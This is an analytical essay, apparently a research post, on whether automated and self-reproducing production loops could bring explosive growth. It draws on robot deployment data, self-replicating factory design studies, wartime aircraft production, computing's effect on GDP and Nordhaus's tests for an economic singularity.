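A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects that getting from a humanlike prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years. Denain and Rivière's figures imply a time close to the lower end of that range. If factories made 10 million humanoids in 2031 and output then grew by 30% a year, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, nine years after the jump in demand.

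Denain and Rivière leave out the work robots could do building more robots, which would shorten these times after the first few waves. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at a factory that could make 10,000 humanoids a year. That comes to about 100 hours of human work per robot, which a robot working nonstop at a third of human speed could do in less than two weeks. Final assembly would therefore be a minor obstacle, since making the reducers and building the factories would take much longer.

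### Robots at work in 2026

Most robots that do useful work don't look like people. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 that year, 11% more than the year before, and 59% of these went to China.

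If the number of robots grows 9% a year, it doubles every eight years. Doubling it in one year would take more than eight times as many new robots as factories installed in 2025. The IFR expects far fewer, forecasting that installations will grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

People also still far outnumber robots in the average factory. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 people. South Korea, the leader, has about one for every nine.

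Some of the fastest growth in robot installations is in industries that the loop would need. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), Chinese metal and machinery companies installed 78,700 robots in 2025, up 44%. Robots also help make robots. An IFR press photo shows machines from the Japanese company Yaskawa assembling other robots, though people still design and install the production lines and make many of the parts.

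Some plants already run with nobody inside. This works best when the product rarely changes and parts arrive in the same position every time. These plants automate only routine operation. People still have to set up the equipment and fix it when it breaks, and a growing loop would need far more of that work than a plant that stays the same size.

Outside factories, Amazon uses more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses, and driverless trucks haul ore at a growing number of mines. These machines do commercial work every day, but each handles a narrow range of jobs in a place that suits it.

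Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that companies shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The Chinese companies Agibot and Unitree made about three-quarters of them. By the end of September the total for the year had passed 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

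The exact number depends on what counts as a humanoid. Many of Agibot's robots have wheels, and Unitree objects to including them, as El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports. For industry, a robot's job matters more than its legs:

| Use of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 34% |
| Research and producing training data | 27% |
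| Guiding and serving the public | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% |

Manufacturing and logistics together received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories were installing roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots. In WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), the research firm Smart Analytics Global says that more than 70% of humanoids went to "industrial and commercial" uses. That may still be consistent with the table, where the categories other than research add up to about 70%. Commercial uses include dancing at trade fairs, which doesn't bring the loop any closer.

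Even the humanoids in factories are mostly still being tested. Carmakers had fewer than 100 in each plant, the IFR's Susanne Bieller said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Agibot has gone further, with groups of robots loading machines and assembling parts for two Chinese suppliers, Longcheer and Joyson. But as of December, Counterpoint said factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer growth likely in the first half of 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that humanoids remain expensive, fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings.

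Robot makers' forecasts have been unreliable. Tesla planned to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. If Chinese companies shipped 97% of them, all other companies together shipped fewer than 600. That count might omit robots that Tesla keeps for its own use, but there would have to be a great many of them for Tesla to be near its planned output.

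Large manufacturers still plan to rely mainly on conventional machines. Toyota estimates that it could need about 400,000 robots from 2028, though it has not yet approved a budget. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that most would be ordinary industrial equipment, some of it to replace old machines.

### The machine shop and the construction site

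A machine shop is fairly close to running without people. Computer-controlled tools already cut metal by themselves, and robot arms load and unload the tools and smooth the finished edges. Drexler says programming the tools is usually straightforward to automate if the part suits them. For long runs of one part, the work left for people is mostly setup, inspection and repair. A shop that makes a different part every hour is harder to automate, because a robot has to clamp each unfamiliar piece firmly and notice when something has gone wrong. Today's AI can do some of this in demonstrations, but few shops could rely on it to run unattended overnight.

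Construction sites are much further from being automated. Autonomous excavators can dig trenches, and machines pour and level concrete, but people still join the pipes, tie the reinforcing steel and guide hanging beams into place. According to Binder, nobody sells a robot for this kind of work because a general construction machine would have been useless without AI to run it. He imagines a boom lift with robot arms in place of the basket, and considers the rest ordinary engineering. He may be right, but somebody still has to design such machines, make them withstand mud and rain, and test them on real sites to find out what they can't do.

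Fitting out the building is harder still, because pipes, ducts and cables have to go into cramped spaces in an order that changes from site to site. Builders can move part of this work into factories. Some data centers already receive whole power rooms assembled and tested, so the crew on site only has to set them down and connect them.

Partial automation would still raise output a lot. If machines did nine-tenths of construction work, today's builders could build ten times as much, but only twice as much if machines did half of it.

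## Self-reproducing factories and space probes: the design studies

A set of machines that could make all its own parts would be a small closed production loop. Engineers have been designing such machines since at least 1980, mostly for space, where sending anything from Earth is expensive and no repair crew is nearby. A design study lists the parts, estimates their mass, power use and output, and checks that the totals add up. This can reveal a missing input or show how long a machine would take to produce its own weight in parts, but it can't show that the drills will stay sharp, that dust will stay out of the bearings, or that the software will handle a jammed part.

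John von Neumann, whose growth model appeared earlier, showed how a machine could copy itself. It follows a tape of instructions to build the new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This answers an old objection that self-reproduction is contradictory because the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

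Von Neumann's machine picks its parts out of a "sea" of spares, which leaves out most of the work of making a copy. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, give an extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting the last fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Their report, from a 1980 NASA summer study, proposed making the task harder in stages. A robot would first assemble its copy from finished parts. Then it would have to make the parts from metal bars and sheets, including the parts of its own machine tools. Finally, it would start from rock and soil. Forty years later, Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, found only machines that assemble ready-made parts.

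### A machine shop in a box

*It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* aims for the metal-bar stage. The proposed Autofac is a metal box about a meter on each side that weighs 50 kilograms. It contains robot arms and small machine tools, and an AI in a distant data center runs it. Its designer estimates that a machinist would need about a year to make every machine in an ordinary machine shop, and a professional machinist agreed. The Autofac's copying time is then

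1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks.

The factor of one-fifth comes from size. If everything is a fifth of the size and the tools move at the same speed, each cut takes a fifth of the time. The factor of one-quarter comes from working day and night, and the factor of two allows for a robot's clumsiness.

At that pace, one Autofac becomes about a thousand in a year and a billion in three years. This is several times faster than Binder's estimates for a whole economy, largely because the five weeks cover only the machine-shop work, while the steel, power and electronics come from elsewhere.

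The designer wants the Autofacs to build their own steel mill eventually, but a mill can't shrink much, because a small batch of molten steel cools too quickly. The smallest practical mill would supply about 15,000 Autofacs, weighing 750 tons in total. Supplying power is even harder. Each Autofac uses three kilowatts, so a billion would use three terawatts, about 15% of the world's present energy use. The proposed site is 400,000 square kilometers of windy Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Windmills there would have to produce 7.5 watts per square meter of land, several times what large wind farms usually produce.

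Steel and lubricant make up 98% of what an Autofac needs by mass. The other 2%, about a kilogram per copy, includes wire, abrasives and all the electronics, and costs far more per kilogram than the steel. A billion copies would take a million tons of these other materials, half of them in the last five weeks.

Readers raised practical doubts. One worried that each generation would be less precise than the last. The designer replied that toolmakers had worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones. Another said a former employer had spent more than ten years trying to automate its machining. Its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more, but they still needed people.

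A third reader asked why a simplified economy should do better than the real one, since manufacturers choose plastic cases and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper than steel ones. The designer answered that the factory is meant to copy itself quickly, not cheaply, as long as its products are worth more than its inputs. That is a fair answer if the goal is growth, but it also explains why no ordinary company has built a self-reproducing factory.

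Missing AI doesn't fully explain why self-reproducing factories haven't been built. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a self-copying machine shop that William Bradley proposed in 1980, in which people would work the machines by remote control. One reader of the Autofac post thought something like this had been technically possible for decades but had never made economic sense. Building one would still be a good way to test whether the hardware can copy itself, before anyone has to trust the software.

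### What living things can and cannot do

Some bacteria double in less than an hour, and duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in a few days, so fast self-copying breaks no law of physics. But the speed depends on the food. The online notes *gardening machines* calculate that yogurt bacteria doubling every four hours would fill the observable universe in under two months, and raise the question of where the milk would come from. Milk supplies ready-made sugar and protein, much as von Neumann's sea supplies parts.

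Plants start from air, water and soil, so they are a better model for a closed loop. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes an acorn as a one-gram, solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. But an oak usually takes decades to produce its first acorns, and no living thing smelts steel, makes computer chips or grows in a vacuum. Biology might therefore supply a loop with chemicals, but not with furnaces or motors.

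### Factories on the Moon

The 1980 NASA study began with a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would dig up the surrounding soil, a chemical plant would separate the useful elements, and workshops would cast and machine the parts. The seed was supposed to make 100 tons of its own components a year. The team chose the one-year copying time as a target and sized the equipment to meet it, so the design is weak evidence that a real factory could copy itself that quickly.

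Even if a factory can copy itself in a year, growth depends on how soon new factories start helping to build others. Suppose the first year is spent on setup. If each factory then builds its own copy alone, capacity after ten years is about 51,000 tons a year. If every finished factory immediately helps build the next one, capacity is about 1.2 million tons a year.

A factory takes longer to copy itself if it must supply all its own materials. Industry on Earth commonly uses 84 chemical elements, and some are so rare in lunar soil that a factory extracting all 84 from it would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. A practical design has to do without the rarest elements or import them.

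The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a lunar plant that copies itself in 90 days but needs about four tons of specialized parts from Earth for each copy. After seven doublings, which would take less than two years, the plants could send 300,000 tons of material into space a year. The last doubling would make 64 copies, so 256 tons of parts would have to arrive from Earth within 90 days.

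*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first version 2012) proposes a way to start industry on the Moon without launching a complete factory. The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tons and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It can't copy itself, but it can make cruder machines, which are 2.5 times as heavy because lunar alloys are weak at first. Those machines then make somewhat better ones. People on Earth operate the robots until the robots can work alone. After six generations of about two years each, the industry needs nothing more from Earth.

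| Manufacturing speed | Landed from Earth | Industry after six generations | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12 tons | 156 tons | 60 |
| Full | 41 tons | 40,000 tons | 100,000 |

The faster plan needs more from Earth because the industry grows large before it can make its own electronics. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of the first set's mass. If Earth had to supply 5% of the final 40,000 tons, it would have to send 2,000 tons, almost 50 times as much as the whole plan allows. The shipments needed for a loop with 95% closure by mass therefore start small but grow with the industry.

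The plan also depends heavily on printing speed. Printers available when the paper was written produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At the lower speed, with power 70% of the time, a 169-kilogram printer needs more than three months to print its own weight, and the other machines still have to be made. Metzger and colleagues find that each generation could then take ten years. They suggest printing molds and casting the parts instead, as ordinary factories do.

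The least convincing step is making the chips. In the plan, robots make nearly all the industry's electronics by the fifth generation, about ten years after the first landing, using lithography machines built on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues expected robots to build these machines as easily as people do on Earth, but the most advanced machines on Earth depend on thousands of suppliers. A lunar industry could begin with much cruder chips, which would be good enough to control motors but not to run advanced AI.

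Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has proposed going back to vacuum tubes, because they could be made from lunar metals, glass and ceramics. Tubes are bulky and use a lot of power, so they are better suited to simple controls. The AI would still need imported chips or a radio link to computers elsewhere.

Launching the hardware might not be the main expense. Landing 12 tons would require about half a billion dollars in launch costs, at $10,000 per kilogram to low orbit and with four kilograms in orbit for every kilogram landed. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that developing the hardware and running a crewed outpost to look after it would take less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. That is affordable, but far more than the launch would cost.

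### A probe that copies two-thirds of itself

Borgue and Hein designed a much smaller machine, a 70-kilogram probe that mines asteroids. It mixes metal powder with a binder, prints parts from this metal clay and assembles them with a robotic arm. It makes 47 kilograms of each copy. The other 23 kilograms, including chips, sensors and solar cells, come from Earth, and the first probe carries a supply of them.

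Most of the 47 kilograms that the probe can copy is mining and printing equipment, which an ordinary probe doesn't need. Each copy therefore saves only about two kilograms of launch mass compared with an ordinary probe, which would weigh 25 kilograms. They estimate that the design launches less mass than ordinary probes only after about 17 copies. Raising the copied share from 70% to 75% lowers that number to seven, and raising it to 90% lowers it to four.

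| Design | Starting mass | Time per copy or generation | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autofac | 50 kilograms | 5 weeks | Electronics and other small parts; at first also steel and power |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year (a target) | Some electronics and other complex parts |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tons | 2 years | Electronics and robots, less in each generation |
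| Borgue and Hein | 70 kilograms | Not estimated | A third of the mass |
| Freitas's interstellar probe | 500 tons | 500 years | Nothing |

The last design, from 1980, is slow mainly because it has to collect fuel for its next journey. Full closure doesn't guarantee fast growth.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg asked how easily a civilization could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. The easier it is, the stranger it seems that none have arrived here. They found that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough if each probe delivered a 30-gram machine, but that a 500-ton machine could require 11,400 years of output. They proposed collecting the energy with a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, made from the planet Mercury.

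The process starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and launchers that throw material into space, where factories turn it into more collectors. These beam their power back to Mercury, and mining speeds up. The main assumptions are:

- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that reaches them.
- A tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
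- Half the material is good enough for collectors, which average 3.9 kilograms per square meter.
- Five years pass before mined material becomes a working collector.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 watts per square meter, so each square meter of collector provides 9,000 × 1/3 × 1/10 = 300 watts for lifting. In a year that lifts about 1,050 kilograms, enough for 135 square meters of new collector. If new collectors started work at once, the swarm would double every two days. With the five-year wait, growth has to satisfy

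g = 135 × e^(−5g)

which gives 0.98 per year, or a doubling every eight and a half months.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. A simplified version that keeps the cost of lifting constant takes about 36 years. It shows which assumption matters most:

| Change to the assumptions | Years to take Mercury apart |
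|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Starting array 100 times smaller | 40 |
| One-tenth as much energy for lifting | 59 |
| Processing takes 10 years | 63 |
| Processing takes 2.5 years | 20 |

Doubling the processing time slows the project more than losing nine-tenths of the lifting energy. The result therefore depends mostly on the five-year processing time, a round number that no design supports. Those five years have to cover refining the material, making the collectors and moving them into place. They also have to cover building the extra mines, factories and launchers for the next round, because the calculation limits energy and raw material but not the number of machines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can automate any task that can be done, including building new factories.

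The last four years also look too fast. If most of the energy that doesn't lift material turned into heat on the planet, Mercury's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away. Most of the processing would have to happen in orbit, or the work would have to slow down. Heat is less of a problem in the early years, and after about 11 years the collectors in the simplified version already deliver more power than the world now uses.

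But the starting point is already a large industry. At the swarm's average weight, one square kilometer of collectors weighs 3,900 tons, almost 100 times what the faster lunar plan lands on the Moon, not counting the mines, launchers and factories.

### When space would start to matter

Expanding into space mainly raises the limit on growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that collecting all the Sun's output would provide about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth could, enough for 30 more doublings. On Earth, land and waste heat become serious problems after about eight or nine doublings, so a loop that doubled every year could grow for most of a decade before it needed to expand into space.

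Orbiting data centers are the best argument for going to space earlier. A satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight, so it needs few batteries, and it doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a small satellite carrying one of Nvidia's H100 chips. The same month, Google announced plans to test its own AI chips on two satellites by early 2027. These projects could provide somewhere to run the loop's chips, but they don't help make more of them. The chips, panels and radiators come from factories on Earth, and a broken part is much harder to replace in orbit.

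The launches would also become a large industry. SpaceX and Tesla aim to make a terawatt of AI chips a year through their Terafab project, mostly for use in space. If the satellites weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, that would mean launching 10 million tons a year, or about 270 flights a day carrying 100 tons each. At that scale, it could become worthwhile to make the heavy parts from lunar material, because lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes far less energy than lifting it off the Earth.

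The technology for that is at an early stage. The space station has had a plastic 3D printer since 2016 and a metal one since 2024. NASA has tested equipment on a Hawaiian volcano for extracting oxygen from soil, and Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil. Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx, the two spacecraft that Borgue and Hein cite as successful asteroid collectors, brought back less than 130 grams of material in total. None of these projects comes close to a machine that makes its own replacement parts in space.

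Space industry therefore belongs late in the loop, unless launches become so cheap that orbit is the easiest place to get power. Even then, the factories would stay on the ground for a long time. Machines that could reproduce themselves on the Moon could almost certainly do it sooner on Earth, where people can buy a missing bearing or fix a jammed conveyor.

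## Industries that have already grown very fast, and what happened to GDP

Some industries have already grown as fast as the argument for explosive growth requires, although nobody has built a factory that copies itself. American aircraft production in the Second World War, computing since the 1970s and AI in the past few years all grew by more than 30% a year for years at a time, and solar capacity came close, at about 27% a year for a decade. Davidson lists the objection that no part of the economy shows any evidence of explosive growth. If that objection is about physical output, these examples show that it is wrong. GDP growth jumped during the war but barely changed in response to computing or AI.

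### American aircraft in the Second World War

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. According to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States didn't have the capacity to build them. In 1944 alone, it built almost twice that many.

| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Weight compared with the year before | US GDP growth |
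|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 25 | – | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 3.7 times | 18% |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 3.5 times | 19% |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 2.4 times | 17% |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 1.5 times | 8% |

The aircraft figures come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. The GDP growth figures come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPCA)* and, for 1941, its *Command-Basis real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*. Because the planes also got bigger, total weight is a better measure of output than the number of planes. Total weight rose 45-fold in four years, a continuous growth rate of 0.95 per year, doubling about every nine months.

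Government orders drove the aircraft industry's growth, and most of the resources came from outside the industry. The workforce grew perhaps 16-fold and floor space 12-fold. Output grew faster still, so the airframe weight produced per worker rose almost threefold. Companies that had assembled planes by hand switched to moving production lines, which unskilled workers could learn to run. Carmakers joined in, and by 1944 Ford's plant at Willow Run was producing more than half as much airframe weight as all of Germany.

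Machine tools were scarce until the end of 1942, and one plant in Omaha had only half of its tools on the day it was due to be fully equipped. Aluminum was scarce until the summer of 1943, and experienced managers were scarce throughout. Ilzetzki finds that pressure from high demand made plants more productive. Each extra 1% of demand raised what a plant could make with given labor and equipment by about a third of a percent, and the gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants already running close to capacity. To separate cause from effect, he used changes in military strategy, such as a decision to buy more bombers, that were unrelated to how any particular plant was performing.

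The aircraft industry's rapid growth is good evidence that a shortage can be less rigid than it looks, and a reason to be cautious about treating today's chip shortage as permanent. But the aircraft industry could take workers, factories and engineers from a much larger economy, which a loop of automated industries could not do if it had already outgrown its suppliers.

The planes also did not help build more planes. Growth was already slowing when output peaked in March 1944, and then the government cut its orders. In August 1945 the industry lost more than half of its remaining workers. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, Field (2018) argues that mass-producing munitions taught manufacturers little that was useful in peacetime, because nobody wanted that mix of products again. In an earlier version of the paper, Field calculates that manufacturing productivity fell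 between 1941 and 1948.

U.S. GDP grew 18.9% in 1942, the highest rate in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*, which begins in 1930. GDP rose by about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944, while aircraft purchases peaked at 10% of pre-war GDP, so aircraft account for roughly an eighth of the increase. Higgs, in *Wartime Prosperity?*, warns against taking the wartime statistics at face value, because the United States was then a command economy. Even if the figures are right, GDP growth stayed well below 30% during the largest mobilization in American history.

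### Computing and AI

The economist William Nordhaus has tracked the price of computing back to the days of manual calculation. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he finds that the cost of a standard computation fell at an average rate of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, so a dollar bought at least 50% more computing each year, on average.

In the 1990s the amount of computer equipment in American businesses, adjusted for quality, grew 21% a year faster than their output. Yet computers made up only 0.7% of the value of private capital in 1990 and 0.5% in 2012, because prices fell about as fast as quantities rose. Productivity growth in American business averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend.

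People also kept working at every other step of production. Payroll software does in a second what once took clerks a week, but it doesn't help bricklayers lay more bricks. Computers did help the computing industry expand, since engineers use them to design chips, but people still had to build the fabs and power stations.

AI has grown faster still. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that AI systems in the United States did about three times as much computing in 2025 as in 2024. Adjusted for better algorithms, their output rose 24-fold. Spending rose only 142%, so the price of AI work of a given quality must have fallen by about 90%. The 24-fold figure, unlike the tripling of computing, relies on benchmark scores, which may be a poor guide to economic value.

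US GDP grew by 2.1% that year. One reason AI didn't raise growth more is that businesses buy much of its output to make something else, and GDP counts only the final product. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had reached final products, GDP growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025. They estimate that the AI sector itself contributed about $250 billion to GDP in 2025, less than 1% of the total and similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines.

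AI contributes more to its own development than aircraft did. The estimates assume that about half of AI computing goes into research and training, which improve the next models. But AI still gets its chips and data centers from industries that people run, and Korinek and McKelvey count these inputs as imports from the human economy.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that slow-improving activities get more expensive because other activities improve. Suppose a factory worker makes ten radios a day, a pianist gives one concert a day, and both earn the same. A concert then costs as much as ten radios. If the factory worker learns to make 100 radios a day and wages rise to match, the pianist's pay has to rise as well, or pianists will leave for other jobs. The pianist still gives one concert a day, but it now costs as much as 100 radios.

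When radios get much cheaper to make and concerts don't, the effect on overall growth depends on how many more radios people buy. If they don't want ten times as many, most of their spending moves to concerts, and overall growth falls towards the growth rate of concerts. This is Baumol's cost disease. In the opposite case, which Nordhaus calls "cost euphoria", people buy so many more of the cheaper goods that the fast-improving industries take a growing share of spending and raise overall growth.

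American consumer spending has shown mild signs of Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across up to 90 categories of consumer goods and services, and found that between 1929 and 2012, spending rose about 4% more in categories where prices rose 10% more. After 1990 the pattern seems to have reversed, though the evidence is too weak to be sure. The effect on growth was tiny either way. In a selection of well-measured industries, shifts in spending lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of gasoline.

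So the cost disease has not slowed economic growth much so far. It would matter far more if one group of industries doubled every year while the rest grew at 2%, because the gap between their growth rates would be many times larger than any in those data.

### The share of spending a fast sector needs

GDP growth is roughly each sector's growth weighted by its share of spending:

GDP growth ≈ s × g + (1 − s) × r

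Here s is the fast sector's share of GDP, g is its growth rate, and r is the growth rate of everything else. A sector that doubles every year has a g of 0.69. With a 2% share, it adds 0.02 × 0.69, or about 1.4 percentage points, to GDP growth. To raise GDP growth to the explosive rate of 0.26 by itself, the sector would need a share of 0.26/0.69, or about 38%.

The sector's share will usually change as it grows. In the table, the sector starts with a 2% share and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 0.02 per year. Each row uses a different elasticity of substitution between the sector's products and everything else. GDP growth starts at 0.03 per year in every row.

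| Elasticity | Yearly fall in the products' relative price | Share after 10 years | GDP growth after 10 years | GDP growth after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | Almost zero | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1.25 | 42% | 7% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 29% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.53 |

In every row, physical output grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but the effect on GDP growth ranges from none in the top row to explosive growth in the bottom row. Computers have mostly resembled the middle of the table. AI has lately been closer to the bottom, since spending on it more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025 even as prices fell steeply. At that pace, AI spending would pass a third of US GDP in four or five years, but much of the money comes from outside investors, who may not keep increasing their funding that fast.

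Household tastes matter less for a closed loop than for radios or phones, because the industries in the loop would sell most of their output to each other. GDP counts new machines as investment, so the loop's share of GDP depends mainly on how much its owners invest. Americans now invest 13% of GDP in physical capital. If all of that went into goods whose output doubled every year, and the share stayed at 13%, those goods would add nine percentage points to growth, which would be extraordinary but short of explosive.

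Reaching 38% would take about three times as much investment. A shift that large is possible, since US government purchases rose from 9% of GDP to 44% during the Second World War. Reaching 38% would require owners or governments to keep putting resources into machines while each machine became cheaper.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus also asked whether the American economy showed signs of approaching a "singularity", which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, computers and software improve by 10% a year and can replace workers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Growth takes off after about 70 years and passes 20% when capital receives 80% of all income. Several statistics should start to change well before then.

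| What should happen | What Nordhaus found in US data |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It drifted slightly downward from 1949 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster, relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 |
| Capital grows faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly |
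| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Software rose from 0.7% to 1.6% between 1990 and 2012, but information equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed after 2000 |

Nordhaus counted capital's share and information capital as positive signs, but projected that both would take about a century or more to reach the levels in his model. In a revised version with the same title, Nordhaus (2021) again concluded that the singularity was not near.

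The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows 12 indicators, some of which update three of his tests. In July 2026 the lab rated two as strong evidence of a transformation: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business capital. It rated four as mild evidence, including electricity generation and the share of information equipment, which had returned to its early-2000s level. The other six, including output and productivity growth, were neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

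Even the two strong ratings are weaker than they sound. The lab compares each statistic with its 2010 trend level, so one that keeps rising at its old pace can eventually count as strong evidence, and both of these have been rising for a long time.

The most relevant indicator for a closed loop, which Nordhaus didn't use, is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would make the product and all its inputs without any paid labor. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly. Despite the AI boom, people's role in making electronics therefore does not seem to be shrinking, at least when measured by what they earn.

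Nordhaus's tests rule out a takeoff already under way when he wrote, but they are less useful for predicting when one will happen. In the bottom row of the table above, the fast sector's share rises from 2% to 10% in the first five years. At that linear rate, it would take another 17 years to reach 37%, but it takes five. A commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, similarly complained that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

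The test of whether capital is growing faster than output could also give the wrong result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped it because machines that run without workers might produce more per dollar of capital. A loop that doubles every year would need unusually little capital for its output, so it would fail this test while growing explosively.

### Whether GDP is the right measure

The case for measuring growth by GDP is that it weights each product by what buyers will pay for a little more of it. If computing gets a thousand times cheaper and people use a thousand times as much, they probably use the last hour of it for something fairly trivial. A count of operations would give that hour the same weight as the first, which they might have used to design a bridge.

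Some critics argue that GDP misses the value of free or rapidly improving products. Nordhaus answers that businesses buy most information technology, so any hidden improvement should show up in the productivity of whatever they sell. For consumer technology, which is about 2.5% of GDP, he supposes that statisticians underestimate productivity growth by as much as 10% a year. He wrote in 2015 that this would hide 0.025 percentage points of growth a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points. That is noticeable next to productivity growth of 1.3%, but far from explosive.

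He also objects to adding up everything people would have been willing to pay. Someone with no water would value it as much as their life, so such totals quickly become infinite. Using market prices avoids this problem, but it also makes GDP a poor measure of what an economy could do if its goals changed.

The main reason to look at physical output instead of dollar value is that a product can become cheaper without becoming less useful. *The Production Record* estimates that American factories produced more airframe weight in 1944 than Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union combined. A B-17 bomber cost 38% less in 1945 than at the start of the war, but it was no less dangerous. Steel, electricity and computing power would likewise remain as useful to a country if their prices fell.

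Korinek and McKelvey add that AI growth, which now barely registers in GDP, could appear there quite suddenly if AI replaces workers. Earlier technologies mostly helped people work, so their effect on output depended on how much people could do with them. If AI replaced the people, buyers would compare its price with a worker's wage instead of with the price of last year's AI, and prices might stop falling so fast. This would move AI towards the bottom row of the table, but only for work that AI can do from start to finish.

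If growth is measured by GDP, the record counts against the claim that a few industries could bring explosive growth by themselves. Computing grew fast enough for decades but never took a large enough share of spending. The record does support the narrower conclusion about energy, materials and computing power if the measure is physical capacity, because output can multiply with little effect on GDP. But it is evidence only that such speed is possible, since none of these industries made most of its own inputs.

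Totals of physical output can also mislead. Manufacturers and the Air Corps were under pressure to deliver as many complete planes as possible, so they neglected spare parts. By the summer of 1941, about a fifth of new planes had to supply parts for the others.

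## Investment, regulation and what forecasters expect

American aircraft makers expanded during the war because the government had promised to buy their planes. A closed production loop would also need someone to pay for its first factories, and permission to build them.

### Who would pay at the start

Employers are the obvious first customers for machines that can do people's work. US workers earn about 55% of the country's output, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly $17 trillion a year, so machines that did even a small part of this work more cheaply would have a large market.

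Patel expects companies to invest $2 trillion in AI in 2027. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, it has to earn about $530 billion a year after running costs. That is only 3% of American pay, but it could exceed AI companies' total revenue in 2027. If customers arrive two years late, the equipment has to earn about $970 billion a year over its remaining three years.

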